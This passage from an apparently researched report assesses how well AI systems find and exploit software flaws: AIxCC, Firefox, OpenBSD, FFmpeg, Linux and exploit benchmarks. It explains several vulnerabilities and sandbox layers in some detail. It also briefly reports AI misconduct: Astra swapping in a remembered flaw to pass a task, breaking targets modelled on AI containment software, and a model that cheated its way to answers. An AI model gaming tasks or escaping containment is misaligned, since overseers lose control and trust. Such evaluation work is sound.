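DARPA puts the cost at about $152 per task and compares this with bug bounties, which can run from hundreds to hundreds of thousands of dollars. The comparison is misleading because $152 is not the cost of finding and repairing a flaw. In Carney's slides, any correct proof, patch, verdict on a warning or linked report counts as a success.

The figure of $152 per success probably counts duplicates too. Lacrosse's system alone submitted more than 1,200 proofs of a single flaw. Total spending was $359,000, which at $152 each would mean about 2,360 successes. The submission figures in Zhang and colleagues imply only about 430 correct submissions after duplicates are removed, at a cost of roughly $835 each.

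Total spending works out to about $5,000 for each of the 72 planted and real flaws in DARPA's count. This figure is high because seven systems searched the same code. Theori spent about $935 for each of its 34 correct proofs, including all its spending on patches. That would buy a little over nine hours of an expert's time at $100 an hour. None of these figures includes the developers' pay over two years.

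### Why reliability decided the ranking

Team Atlanta scored almost 80% more than the runner-up, but Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the gaps between teams to how reliably the systems ran. Trail of Bits and Theori were competitive early on, then almost stopped scoring. The likely cause was Wireshark, which took up about a terabyte of disk space once compiled and could crash a system that managed its storage badly. Lacrosse's main scheduling computer ran out of memory and never recovered. 42-b3yond-6ug earned the second-most points for proofs but lost most of its patch points because of a bug in how it submitted patches.

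Team Atlanta, the winner, was lucky as well as careful. Hours before the deadline, the team discovered that its system, Atlantis, would not patch any file with "fuzz" in its path, a rule meant to protect the harnesses. The organisers had put "ossfuzz" in the project names in the team's last test, so the rule might have stopped Atlantis from patching anything. In the final, Atlantis silently failed on all the Java tasks from Apache POI.

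To see how hard the tasks were, Zhang and colleagues later ran basic tools on them. An ordinary fuzzer found 34 of the 63 planted flaws: 30 of the 40 in C but only four of the 23 in Java. A minimal patching agent repaired 31, and Anthropic's Claude Code, using a model from early 2025, repaired 33. They conclude that a system applying such tools reliably could have finished in the top three. Their tests were easier than the contest, because the fuzzer ran only on harnesses known to lead to flaws and the patching agents received inputs known to cause crashes. Still, about half of the contest did not require exceptional skill at finding or repairing flaws.

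Language models made the most difference on the other half. Six of the systems each found 7 to 16 flaws that the ordinary fuzzer had missed. Together they found 22 such flaws, 15 of them in tasks about a recent code change, where a system had a good idea of where to look. The researchers credit the models for most of this, but they did not rerun the systems without the models.

All seven teams released their code, but after the contest Chin, Kim and colleagues (2026) found in *OSS-CRS* that other people largely couldn't use the systems, because each depended on cloud infrastructure that no longer existed. They adapted Atlantis to run locally, and it found 10 previously unknown bugs, three of them high-severity, in eight open-source projects.

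### What stayed out of reach

All of the systems missed certain planted flaws. Two in curl were behind several steps of encryption or encoding, and the models' small errors at each step added up. Others, in the PDF library PDFBox, made the program hang. Once a fuzzer had found one hang, it kept triggering it and could not reach the others.

Neither the finalists nor the basic agents could patch seven of the Java flaws, four of which were infinite loops. Patching agents rely heavily on the crash report to locate the cause, and a program that hangs produces a very limited one.

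Many patches also passed every automatic test but were still wrong. In Zhang and colleagues' later tests, experts inspected patches that had passed the automatic tests and rejected 38% of Claude Code's and 46% of the minimal agent's. One patch stopped an image library from crashing but made it produce the wrong colours at the edges of pictures. Others ended an infinite loop after a fixed number of rounds without fixing its cause. In the contest, 16% of Team Atlanta's patches and 21% of Trail of Bits' were incorrect. These are limits of 2025 systems, and by 2026 general-purpose models such as Mythos Preview were finding flaws with much simpler scaffolds.

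### From Mayhem to AIxCC

DARPA's previous contest of this kind, the 2016 Cyber Grand Challenge, did lead to a match between a machine and elite hackers. Seven machines played an attack-and-defence capture-the-flag (CTF) game with compiled programs for more than eight hours. Mayhem, built by the Pittsburgh company ForAllSecure, won the $2 million first prize, and the organisers of DEF CON's CTF invited it to play against the human finalists that same weekend. Mike Walker, who ran the challenge for DARPA, predicted in the agency's announcement (DARPA, 2016) that "any finish for the machine save last place would be shocking."

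The 2016 machines had to do more of an attacker's job than the 2025 systems, but on much simpler software. The programs were written for the contest by its organisers and ran on an artificial system that offered only seven basic operations. AIxCC used real projects with up to 4.9 million lines of code, but its competitors did not have to attack each other.

AIxCC is only indirect evidence of whether AI matches elite hackers. No human team attempted the tasks, so nobody knows whether a leading CTF team would have found 30 of the 63 planted flaws in the same time, or all of them. A proof of vulnerability also only had to trigger the flaw, which can be far short of a working exploit. The systems had the source code, a harness leading into the program and, in most tasks, a record of which lines had changed.

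The contest is better evidence about autonomy, because the systems worked for almost six days without human guidance. But experts had built much of their knowledge into the systems beforehand, so the results still came from experts and AI working together. Trail of Bits' specialists, for example, broke the work into small, fixed steps and used models only where traditional tools fell short. Shellphish, whose machine had come third in 2016, built 53 separate components for its 2025 system.

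## Flaws AI found in widely used software

Outside contests such as AIxCC, AI found many unplanted flaws in 2025 and 2026 in programs that experts had been checking for decades. The Firefox browser is the most useful case because its maker, Mozilla, rated the flaws itself and compared the models with the best human researchers.

### Firefox

Anthropic began testing its models on Firefox after Claude Opus 4.5 had nearly solved CyberGym, a test in which models reproduce known vulnerabilities. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes first giving Opus 4.6 old versions of the browser. The model reproduced a high percentage of the flaws people had found in those versions, but it might have read about them in training, so the researchers asked it to find new flaws in the current version. After twenty minutes, it reported that the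 JavaScript engine, which runs the programs inside web pages, used memory it had already released. While three researchers checked and reported this flaw, the model produced fifty more inputs that crashed the browser.

The search covered nearly 6,000 Firefox files, and Anthropic sent Mozilla 112 reports. They contained 22 vulnerabilities, found over two weeks. Mozilla rated 14 of these high-severity, almost a fifth of the number of high-severity Firefox flaws fixed in all of 2025. Carlini and colleagues say that all 112 reports were true positives, meaning that each described a real bug, but 90 of those bugs were not security-sensitive. Mozilla's *Hardening Firefox with Anthropic’s Red Team* says that some of the less serious findings overlapped with what fuzzers usually catch, though the model also found kinds of logic error that fuzzers had missed.

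Mozilla then built its own bug-finding system and tried an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in it. Firefox 150, released in April 2026, fixed 271 vulnerabilities the model found. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) rates 180 of them high, 80 moderate and 11 low. Normal browsing, such as opening a web page, can trigger a high-severity flaw. A moderate one requires unusual steps from the victim, and a low one does little harm. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, compared with 20 to 30 a month in 2025.

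*Mozilla uses Anthropic's Mythos to uncover 271 bugs in Firefox 150* (Jacobs) contrasts the 271 bugs with the 22 that Opus 4.6 found. The comparison probably exaggerates how much better the newer model is. Anthropic's researchers searched with Opus 4.6 from outside Mozilla, while Mozilla ran Mythos in a system designed around its own code and testing tools. Mozilla had already found many unknown vulnerabilities by running Opus 4.6 in that system, and it credits the improvement to better techniques as well as better models. Separating the two effects would require running both models on the same code with the same system.

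Mozilla's support for the parity view is unusually strong. Its *The zero-days are numbered*, which Jacobs attributes to Firefox's chief technology officer, Bobby Holley, calls Mythos Preview "every bit as capable" as the world's best security researchers. Mozilla had found no category or complexity of vulnerability that people can find and the model can't, and had seen no flaw that an elite human researcher could not have found.

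Mozilla is well placed to judge because it has spent years studying reports from leading researchers. It doesn't sell the model, although it worked closely with Anthropic and had early access. But its statement is an expert opinion about the flaws that were found, and Mozilla did not test people and the model on the same search. The statement also partly supports the speed-up view, because it implies that enough skilled people could have done all of this work.

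### How the search works

The first step is to decide where to look. Carlini and colleagues have the model grade every file from 1 to 5. A file that only defines constants gets a 1, while one that reads raw data from the internet or checks logins might get a 5. Hundreds of copies of the model then work through the files from the highest grade down, each taking a different file so that they don't all find the same flaw. At Mozilla, people help choose the files and functions.

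Each copy reads its code and forms a hypothesis, for example that the program checks the end of a range but not the start. It then runs the program to test this, adding debugging code if necessary. In its basic instruction, Mozilla tells the model that there is a bug in this part of the code and asks it to find the bug and build a test case. The test case is essential because Mozilla's earlier experiments, in which models such as GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 analysed code without running it, produced too many false alarms to be practical.

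Mozilla runs the tests on versions of Firefox with sanitizers, the error checks that AIxCC's fuzzers also relied on. A crash in these versions is strong evidence of a memory flaw. Techzine's *Mozilla* reports that a second language model then evaluates the first one's results before security researchers review them. In the last step of Anthropic's system, a fresh copy of the model also judges whether each report is real and interesting. This removes flaws that are technically valid but would affect almost nobody.

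Ben Asher and colleagues call a tool that reliably confirms success a "task verifier" and say such tools helped them find the Firefox flaws. Human researchers use sanitizers too, but they can't test ideas on thousands of files at once.

Models can also set up older tools, such as fuzzers. OpenAI's *patch the planet* describes engineers at Trail of Bits, the AIxCC runner-up, using GPT‑5.5‑Cyber to build a complete fuzzing lab with dozens of entry points in less than a day. They estimate that doing this by hand would have taken at least several weeks. The engineers set the objectives and refined the prompts, so this is an example of AI making experts faster.

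### The OpenBSD and FFmpeg flaws

The 27-year-old flaw that Mythos Preview found in OpenBSD shows the kind of reasoning these searches can involve. It is in the code for TCP, the protocol that splits data into numbered packets and resends any that get lost. OpenBSD keeps a list of the gaps in what the other machine has received, and updates it when that machine reports receiving a new range of data. The code checked that the end of the range was plausible but did not check the start.

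That mistake was normally harmless. The model then found that if one report both closed the only gap in the list and opened a new one, the system would try to write to an invalid address and crash. For this to happen, the start of the range had to appear both below one number and above a higher one. That is possible because the numbers wrap around after reaching a maximum, as hours do on a clock, and OpenBSD's method of comparing them fails when they are very far apart. Nothing checked the start, so an attacker could choose a value that satisfied both conditions.

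Each step is ordinary, but it is hard to see that a missing check, a mistake in handling a list and a quirk of arithmetic combine into something an outsider can trigger. The successful run cost less than $50, but Carlini and colleagues rightly say that nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed. The full search of about a thousand runs cost under $20,000 and also produced several dozen other findings. The same money would buy about 200 hours of an expert's time at $100 an hour, and nobody knows whether a leading researcher would have found the flaw in that time.

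Finding the 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a library that many video services use, required less elaborate reasoning. FFmpeg divides each frame of video into slices and keeps a table of which slice each part of the picture belongs to. In this table, the number 65,535 means "no slice". But the counter that numbers the slices can also reach 65,535, so a frame with enough slices contains a real slice with that number. FFmpeg then treats a position outside the picture as part of that slice and writes outside its memory. This never happens in ordinary use because real videos have only a handful of slices per frame.

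The underlying mistake in FFmpeg dates from 2003, and a 2010 rewrite turned it into a vulnerability. Neither fuzzers nor human reviewers had caught it, even though researchers had written entire papers on how to fuzz media libraries like FFmpeg. Several hundred AI runs on FFmpeg cost about $10,000 and also found other important flaws.

Neither flaw would be much use to an attacker who wanted control of a machine. The OpenBSD flaw, the most serious the model found there in a thousand runs, lets someone crash a server remotely. Carlini and colleagues think the FFmpeg flaw would be hard to turn into a working exploit. The two examples are much stronger evidence that AI can read well-tested code carefully than that it can break into it.

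### OpenSSL, Linux and Google's Big Sleep

Other groups had similar results, some with earlier models. Google's Big Sleep, an agent from its DeepMind and Project Zero teams, found a memory flaw in the database SQLite in 2024, before the faulty code reached an official release. In August 2025 Google announced a first batch of 20 flaws in projects including FFmpeg. It said the agent had found and reproduced each flaw by itself, and that a human expert checked the reports before they went out.

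OpenSSL, a library that encrypts much of the world's internet traffic, provides a rare comparison between AI and other researchers. *AI found 12 of 12 OpenSSL zero-days*, an account by the developers of an AI system, credits that system with all 12 flaws that OpenSSL's maintainers announced together in January 2026. The developers point out that the maintainers are conservative about what they count as a vulnerability and quietly fix or reject many reported problems, so people outside the company decided which findings mattered. The score covers only flaws that someone found and reported, so it doesn't show what share of OpenSSL's flaws the system can find. It also doesn't show how many skilled people were searching OpenSSL at the time.

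People's share of the work of finding flaws in the Linux kernel has fallen quickly. *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899* describes how Heelan found a zero-day in the kernel's file-sharing server using OpenAI's o3 without a scaffold. But Heelan was already auditing that server and had found other flaws in it, so an expert had chosen a promising place to look. By 2026, Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic had used Claude Code to find several remotely exploitable kernel flaws, including one that was 23 years old. "I have never found one of these in my life before," he told a conference, according to *Claude Code Found a Linux Vulnerability Hidden for 23 Years*. Carlini has an interest in praising his employer's model, but he is also an experienced security researcher, which makes the result notable.

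OpenAI ran a much larger search in October 2026. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits* (2026) describes how one group of agents picked out the 7% of the kernel that mattered most for security and that ordinary users could reach, roughly three million of its more than 40 million lines. A second group searched those lines in 12 hours and listed 2,308 possible bugs. Other agents then spent 30 hours trying to trigger them and succeeded with 1,724, or about 75%. TechRadar's *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel* reports that only 3% of the remaining candidates failed because the model had misanalysed the code.

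OpenAI reported that the agents found 948 distinct flaws and wrote working exploits for them. Only 588 of the flaws were previously unknown, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with ‘Critical’ cybersecurity rating*. The run cost about $1.2 million in computing, or about $2,060 for each unknown flaw, including the exploits and patches. By the time OpenAI finished its analysis, after ten days, 61 of the 948 flaws already had patches in the main version of Linux, another 43 had patches in preparation, and people were publicly reporting or discussing 299 more. This overlap suggests that many other people, probably also using AI, were finding the same flaws at about the same time.

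The Linux developers have not yet independently confirmed or rejected most of these findings. At their suggestion, OpenAI reported the most serious ones first, and by early November it had sent 304 that it considered critical.

### How serious the flaws are

A large count can include many trivial flaws. This is a fair criticism of the 112 reports from Opus 4.6, but a weaker one of the 271 flaws in Firefox 150, because Mozilla rated two-thirds of them high-severity. Mozilla bases that rating on how the program crashes and assumes that any such flaw might be exploitable with enough effort. It doesn't usually build exploits to check, so the rating doesn't show that a flaw can be used in an attack. In a separate test, Opus 4.6 turned the flaws it had found into exploits only twice in several hundred attempts, though Mythos Preview later did much better.

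Some of the Firefox flaws are sandbox escapes, which an attacker can use only after taking control of the renderer. Mozilla lets the model simulate that control by altering Firefox's code, as long as the altered code runs only inside the sandbox. Mozilla's human bounty hunters work under similar rules, so the model gets no special advantage.

Anthropic says it found thousands of further flaws in other software, but the only evidence of their severity comes from a sample of 198 reports. Carlini and colleagues had contractors review these reports, and the contractors' severity ratings matched the model's in 89% of cases and were within one level in 98%. The model's ratings are therefore probably not wildly exaggerated. But Anthropic hired the contractors, and the maintainers of the affected software may rate some of the flaws lower.

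Changes in how projects count flaws also make totals hard to compare. Mozilla used to group memory flaws found by its own staff under a single entry in the public vulnerability catalogue, but it now publishes each one separately. Braun and Kerschbaumer (2026) add in *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3* that catalogue counts alone are not a reliable measure of security, because companies don't have to list the flaws they discover themselves.

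### Whether experts had looked

Mozilla's published Firefox examples support both sides of the argument over whether experts had missed such flaws or had never looked closely. One is a 20-year-old flaw in how the browser handles XSLT, an old language for transforming documents that few websites use. Another appears when a web page adds more than 65,535 rows to a certain kind of table. Fuzzers had missed this second flaw for years, but it is a counter overflow, one of the oldest mistakes in programming, and a very small test triggers it.

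A third flaw was in the part of the JavaScript engine that turns a page's code into fast machine instructions. It could have let an attacker read and change the browser's memory. Mozilla says its own staff and outside researchers had fuzzed this code extensively, so neglect is a much less convincing explanation for this flaw. A fourth, 15 years old, depended on a combination of unusual conditions in distant parts of the browser. Mozilla's engineers were clearly impressed by the quality of the reports as well as the number.

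According to Mozilla, experts can reason through source code to find flaws that fuzzers miss, but there are too few experts and the work is slow. On this account, the models are roughly as skilled as those experts and can examine far more code. That would explain why AI found hundreds of flaws but none that a human expert couldn't have found.

The models also had the source code in all of these searches, which makes the task easier than working from a compiled program. Human experts had the same advantage, because anyone can read the source of Firefox, Linux, OpenBSD, FFmpeg and OpenSSL, so this doesn't weaken the comparison with people on open-source software. It does limit how far the results apply to closed products.

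### Failed searches and missed flaws

Reports of AI discoveries rarely include the failures. Anthropic gave the total cost of its OpenBSD search, and OpenAI gave the cost of its Linux run and the number of candidates that did not reproduce. Mozilla did not publish the number or cost of the runs behind its 271 flaws, but it did describe one kind of failure. Human researchers had previously escaped Firefox's sandbox by tampering with the templates from which JavaScript builds its objects, and Mozilla responded by locking those templates. Mozilla found in its logs that the models tried this route many times and that the new design stopped them. A human expert might have failed there too, so these failures are stronger evidence that the defence works than that the models lack skill.

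Later searches give some idea of how many flaws an earlier search missed. OpenAI used GPT-6 Cyber, a version of GPT-6 Astra trained for security work, to find 81 more Firefox flaws that Mozilla rated high-severity. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026) quotes Brian Grinstead, a senior Firefox engineer, as saying that the model found them after Mozilla had hardened the browser with several generations of frontier models. Some of the flaws may have been in new code, but the earlier models and human experts had missed the rest, so Mythos Preview had not come close to finding everything.

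People outside the AI companies were still finding flaws. Firefox 159, released on 27 October 2026, fixed 167 flaws, 108 of them high-severity. According to Tamindir's *Firefox 159'da 167 Açık Kapandı, 41'ini OpenAI Bildirdi*, Mozilla's security bulletin credits 102 to its own team, 41 to OpenAI and 24 to independent researchers. All of OpenAI's were high-severity, but none was a sandbox escape. Mozilla's team reported 12 of the 13 sandbox escapes, and an independent researcher, Yaqoub Aldurayhim, reported the other. These credits don't show how people compare with AI, because Mozilla's team uses frontier models and the independent researchers may too.

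## Turning flaws into working attacks on browsers and operating systems

Most of the Firefox flaws that AI found came with a severity rating but no exploit. Only a small number of specialists could build an exploit for a modern browser or operating system. Frontier models began doing this work in 2026. It is hard to judge how close they come to those specialists, partly because several of the tests left out some of the defences that make the work difficult.

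### Why one flaw is rarely enough

A memory flaw usually gives an attacker one limited ability, such as reading a few bytes that should be inaccessible. Exploit developers turn these abilities into reliable ones, called primitives. The most valuable primitives let them read or write at any memory address.

Browser and operating system makers add separate defences so that one primitive doesn't directly give an attacker control. For example, address randomisation hides the kernel's memory layout, so an attacker who can write anywhere in the kernel may still need a second flaw that reveals it.

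Chrome has an extra barrier inside the renderer. V8, its JavaScript engine, keeps the objects a page creates in a walled-off region of memory called the V8 sandbox. A flaw in V8 may at first let an attacker control only that region. The attacker then has to break out of it before trying to escape the separate sandbox around the renderer.

A wrong guess about memory can crash the program, and a real attacker may get only one try. Carlini and colleagues distinguish hard barriers from defences that only make an attack tedious. They expect models to weaken the second kind most, because a model can work through tedious steps quickly and cheaply.

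### Anthropic's Firefox test

Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4.6 to write working exploits for flaws the model had found in the JavaScript engine of Firefox 147. Mozilla had patched all the flaws in Firefox 148. Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. When Anthropic repeated the test with Claude Mythos Preview, the model produced 181 working exploits. In 29 more attempts, it gained control of the processor's registers, a late step towards an exploit.

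The success rate can't be calculated from these numbers, because Carlini and colleagues say only that there were "several hundred" attempts. The 181 successes would be 60% of 300 attempts but 20% of 900. Many of the 181 must also be repeated successes on the same flaws, since Anthropic had sent Mozilla only 112 reports from Opus 4.6's whole search.

The target was a test program that imitated one of Firefox's content processes, which do the same job as Chrome's renderer. It lacked the sandbox that normally surrounds the process and the browser's other layered defences, so the exploits would still have needed a sandbox escape to work against a real user. The test is good evidence that Mythos Preview was far better than its predecessor at one hard part of building a browser attack, but weak evidence of how it would perform against hardened targets.

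In another test, the models had to find the flaws themselves. Anthropic ran each model on roughly 7,000 entry points in about a thousand open-source projects and graded the worst crash by severity from 1 to 5. Opus 4.6 reached level 3 only once. Mythos Preview reached level 5, full control of what the program does next, on ten fully patched targets. That is a tiny share of the entry points, but each model had only one run at each.

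Carlini and colleagues also report attacks on complete systems with every defence on. For several browsers, Mythos Preview found the flaws and built the read and write primitives by itself. Anthropic's researchers then worked with the model to make the attacks more serious. In one case, they produced a web page that let an attacker write to the operating system's kernel when someone visited it. It is unclear how much of the later work on this attack the researchers did.

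The model also took over computers running Linux and FreeBSD, another free operating system. On Linux, it chained two, three or four flaws in nearly a dozen cases to give an ordinary user administrator control. It couldn't attack Linux across a network, although it scanned the code several thousand times and found many flaws that an outsider could trigger. On FreeBSD, it built an exploit that gave an outsider full control of a server, with no human help after the first request, but the usual defences didn't protect the code it attacked. These results suggest that layered defences could still stop Mythos Preview.

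### Where models get stuck

*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) measured how far models get in exploiting 41 known flaws in V8. For each flaw, the model receives the source code, a short description, the patch and debugging tools, but no working exploit. It has 300 turns, each with one round of reasoning and one action. Software then checks for 16 capabilities, from reaching the faulty code to running the attacker's own code. It repeats the checks with memory arranged differently, so an exploit that relies on a copied address fails.

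The table shows on how many of the 41 flaws each model reached a given stage in at least one of three attempts.

| Model | Triggered the flaw | Gained a primitive inside the V8 sandbox | Gained one outside it | Ran its own code | Average cost per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37 | 35 | 21 | 18 | $204 |
| GPT-5.5 | 27 | 13 | 2 | 0 | $51 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 16 | 0 | 0 | $28 |
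| Claude Opus 4.7 | 24 | 12 | 0 | 0 | $30 |

The V8 sandbox stopped almost every public model. Only GPT-5.5 got past it, exploiting one flaw to run its own code when it worked in Codex, OpenAI's scaffold. Many failed attempts ended well before the 300-turn limit, so a higher limit might not have helped. Mythos Preview usually escaped the sandbox once it could reach a primitive outside the sandbox, and it typically succeeded in two of three attempts on the flaws it exploited.

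One of Mythos Preview's exploits impressed specialists. It worked almost every time, whereas the published exploits for the same flaw worked only some of the time. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) quotes Seunghyun Lee, who co-wrote the benchmark, as saying that he and the developer of an earlier exploit had once discussed the same plan but quickly dismissed it as too complex.

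Lee, who has reported more than 20 browser vulnerabilities, judged Mythos Preview to be on a par with a competent human browser researcher, according to Developments Today's *Benchmarking a more dangerous capability frontier*. Few hackers can do that job, so this is closer to elite skill than "competent" suggests. But he reached this view by reviewing the model's results and didn't give other researchers the same tasks.

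His co-author, David Brumley, also works for the bug-bounty company Bugcrowd. Brumley said the model had found solutions "that even top-tier hackers missed", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Mythos Outperforms GPT5.5 on Google Chrome Vulnerability Exploits* (2026). He also warned against assuming the results would carry over to other kinds of software.

ExploitBench leaves out much of an attacker's work. The model doesn't have to find the flaw, and V8 runs outside the full browser, so there is no second sandbox to escape. The benchmark also doesn't test whether an exploit would work on an unknown version of V8, get past security software or do anything useful once it had control.

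Results from ExploitGym, a broader benchmark, suggest that exploitation was difficult for Mythos Preview even with some defences switched off. The benchmark covers 898 patched flaws in ordinary programs, V8 and the Linux kernel. Cheng and colleagues report that Mythos Preview exploited the intended flaw in 157 cases (17%), compared with 15 for Opus 4.6. Each attempt had a two-hour limit, which probably lowered the score.

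### What GPT-6 Astra did

GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench in September 2026. In each of the 41 tasks, it ran its own code in at least one of five attempts. OpenAI ran the test without the safeguards that apply to public users. *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (OpenAI, 2026) warns that the score may be too high because Astra had probably seen some of these old flaws in training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, so it used a different V8 flaw that it remembered. Mythos Preview had built the exploit that Lee admired for the flaw Astra gave up on. Astra's perfect score doesn't mean that it could exploit every flaw it was given.

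To reduce this problem, OpenAI built a similar test from 20 high-severity V8 flaws that became public between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data ended. Astra ran its own code much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did and wrote far less text. It also found two zero-days and used them in its exploits. These results are much better evidence of skill than the perfect score, but they compare Astra only with an older model.

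OpenAI also tested Astra on 22 targets modelled on the kinds of software it uses to contain its AI systems. All but one of the flaws involved were zero-days. Astra broke 10 of the targets and Sol broke one. Astra did best against runtimes, the programs that run other code, breaking four of five. It broke five of 14 programs that read files and one of three that filter network traffic.

The most impressive results came from attacks on a widely used browser and an operating system kernel. OpenAI called these tests "expert-led" and later explained that the experts could supervise the model for safety and check its results, but could not give it ideas or steer its research. Astra received a goal, the target's source code and finished builds, and standard tools. It could search the web and run up to 64 copies of itself at once.

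After 29 hours, Astra had a working exploit chain that escaped the browser's sandbox. The experts then found that this build lacked some of the defences in the public version, so they asked Astra to adapt its exploit to the official release, which took another 12 hours. When the browser opened a file that Astra had prepared, the exploit ran commands on the computer. The experts gave Astra little help for such a hard task, since they let it know that its first exploit wasn't good enough but couldn't suggest improvements under OpenAI's rules.

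The kernel exploit took no more than 12 hours and gave an ordinary user full control of the machine. OpenAI first said that Astra had combined several flaws, but according to the system card, Astra found several and used one to complete the attack. Combining several flaws is usually harder than using one.

The system card gives running times for these attacks but still omits their success rates, their costs and how reliably the finished exploits work. The running times also understate the effort. If all 64 copies had worked throughout, the browser attack would have taken more than 2,600 hours of agent time. OpenAI is withholding the products' names while the flaws may still be unpatched, so outsiders can't yet check the attacks.

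### Whether Astra met the Critical threshold

OpenAI rates a model Critical if it can either build working zero-day exploits of every severity for many hardened, critical systems without human intervention or, given only a high-level goal, carry out a new attack strategy against hardened targets from start to finish.

The browser and kernel exploits are strong evidence for most of the zero-day condition. Astra found the flaws itself, the browser was the official release, the kernel was in a hardened configuration, and people contributed very little. It is doubtful whether Astra meets the "many" part of the condition, because OpenAI describes only two successes of this kind and the programs Astra broke in the 22-target test were not necessarily hardened. OpenAI's agents wrote 948 exploits in October, but these were all for one operating system, Linux, and came after the rating.

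OpenAI also describes the threshold more loosely in its announcement than in its definition. It says that Astra can do this work "without a person guiding each step", which would allow more human help than the definition's "without human intervention".

Astra met the other condition if a single browser counts as a target, because it worked out the whole attack from a stated goal. The evidence in September was weaker if the target has to be an organisation's network. In tests by the AI security company Irregular, Astra completed nine of ten simulated multi-stage attacks at least once, with an average success rate of 59%. Its later success on AISI's Zero Energy network is closer to what the condition describes.

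OpenAI's rating therefore seems reasonable, although the evidence for the browser and kernel attacks still comes almost entirely from OpenAI.

### Current products with no planted flaws

Irregular also ran the best outside test of Astra's ability to break real products. *FrontierCyber* describes a set of tasks on physical phones, databases, networks and everyday software. Irregular plants no flaws and doesn't tell the model where to look. For example, the model might have to read the contacts on a phone, starting from a web page open in the phone's browser. It succeeds only if it recovers a hidden string or otherwise proves it reached the goal. Some tasks use older versions with known flaws, so a success doesn't always involve a zero-day.

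Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives these success rates:

| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite (7 tasks) | 0% | 0% |
| All 226 tasks | 15% | 38% |

Astra's successes included using a zero-day in a widely used database to run commands on the server. It also found that an app on an up-to-date phone could change or delete text messages when it had permission only to read them.

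Irregular set the tiers by predicting each task's difficulty from features of the target, such as how closely experts had already examined the code, how strong its defences were and how many steps an attack would probably need. It didn't time people, although the tier names suggest levels of human skill. Help Net Security's *Scoring AI hackers when there is no answer key* (2026) points out that nobody knows in advance how hard an unsolved target will be. In an older set of tests, Irregular expected practitioners with limited experience to solve the Easy tasks, but we can't infer from that how long a FrontierCyber task would take a person.

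The predictions also don't match the results very well. Both models did better on Hard tasks than on Medium ones, and Sol's success rate was nearly the same on Easy, Medium and Hard. Irregular's ratings may not reflect how difficult the tasks are for AI. Different kinds of target in each tier could also explain some of the mismatch.

Astra's failure on all seven Elite tasks doesn't show that such targets are beyond it, because a model with a one-in-five chance on each would still fail all seven about 21% of the time. Irregular saw no successful attack on any fully hardened target, which is more informative. Astra did take control of a browser's JavaScript engine, but Irregular had switched off the sandbox around web content.

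Irregular's results seem to conflict with OpenAI's report that Astra escaped a browser's sandbox. In *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, Gooding rightly warns against treating the two sets of results as one. OpenAI let Astra use the web and many copies of itself for 41 hours, whereas Irregular gave it no access to the public internet. The targets and budgets may also have differed. Both results could be correct if Astra can break some fully defended products with a lot of computing but usually fails with less. But Irregular's tests don't confirm OpenAI's most important claim.

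Irregular's comparison covers only Sol and Astra. When it tested the open-weight model GLM-5.3 in October, it used its simulated multi-stage attacks instead, and the model completed three of 13, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). Scores for later models would also be hard to compare with Astra's. Irregular says even the same tasks become easier over time as people publish flaws and techniques, so models have to be tested at the same time.

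### Time, price and success rates for people

The published human times are estimates. Carlini and colleagues say that Mythos Preview took hours to write some exploits that expert penetration testers thought would have taken them weeks. But penetration testers are often generalists, and a browser specialist might have been much faster.

They also say that a skilled researcher has typically needed days or weeks to turn a known flaw into an exploit. Mythos Preview built one for a known Linux flaw in half a day for under $1,000, and a more complicated one in less than a day for under $2,000. At $100 an hour, $2,000 would buy 20 hours of an expert's time. Both exploits depended on a setting that is off on most hardened machines, so they are better evidence of speed and low cost than of success against strong defences.

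Google pays $10,000 for a working exploit for a V8 flaw like those in ExploitBench, even if the flaw is already public, but only to the first person who submits one. Mythos Preview's three attempts at each of the 41 flaws cost about $25,000 in total. Including the failures, that is about $1,400 for each flaw it exploited, much less than the reward. But the reward does not measure what the work costs a specialist.

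The closest human standard for Astra's browser attack is the Pwn2Own contest in Berlin, which offered $175,000 for an attack on Chrome that escaped the sandbox. OpenAI hasn't shown that Astra's exploit would succeed under the contest's rules, but nothing in its account suggests that the exploit would fail.

Success rates are harder still to compare. Researchers count a model's failures, at least in benchmarks, but specialists rarely publish theirs.

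Skilled people now use the same models. *php2shell*, a blog post by Hacktron, a company that uses AI to find flaws, says researchers with access to frontier models produced almost all the recent high-profile exploits. Its examples include a complete attack on Chrome by Brendan Dolan-Gavitt and XBOW. This suggests experts and models still work well together.

Hacktron also tested whether models could adapt an exploit to a different system, which ExploitBench does not test. It gave five models a working exploit for PHP, the software behind many websites, and asked them to make it work on another server. Claude Mythos 5.1 succeeded in about three and a half hours and GPT-5.6 Sol in just over six, while the three open-weight models failed. This was a small test by a company with a commercial interest, but it shows that the best models can do more than produce an exploit for one fixed version.

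None of these studies gave elite exploit developers and a frontier model the same unfamiliar target, tools, time and budget, and counted the failures on both sides. Irregular could approximate this comparison by inviting teams of browser and phone specialists to attempt its Elite tasks. Until someone does this, nobody can say whether the best human teams would beat Astra's score of zero out of seven in the same time.

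## Reverse engineering of compiled programs and analysis of malware

In most of the tests described so far, the models could read the source code, but real attackers and defenders often can't. *The Next Challenge for Agentic Cybersecurity* (Spence, Assaderaghi and colleagues, 2026) cites a US government catalogue of flaws that attackers have exploited, 46.5% of which come from vendors that don't release source code. Malware authors don't publish theirs either. Anyone who wants to understand such software has to reverse-engineer the compiled program.

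### What compiling removes

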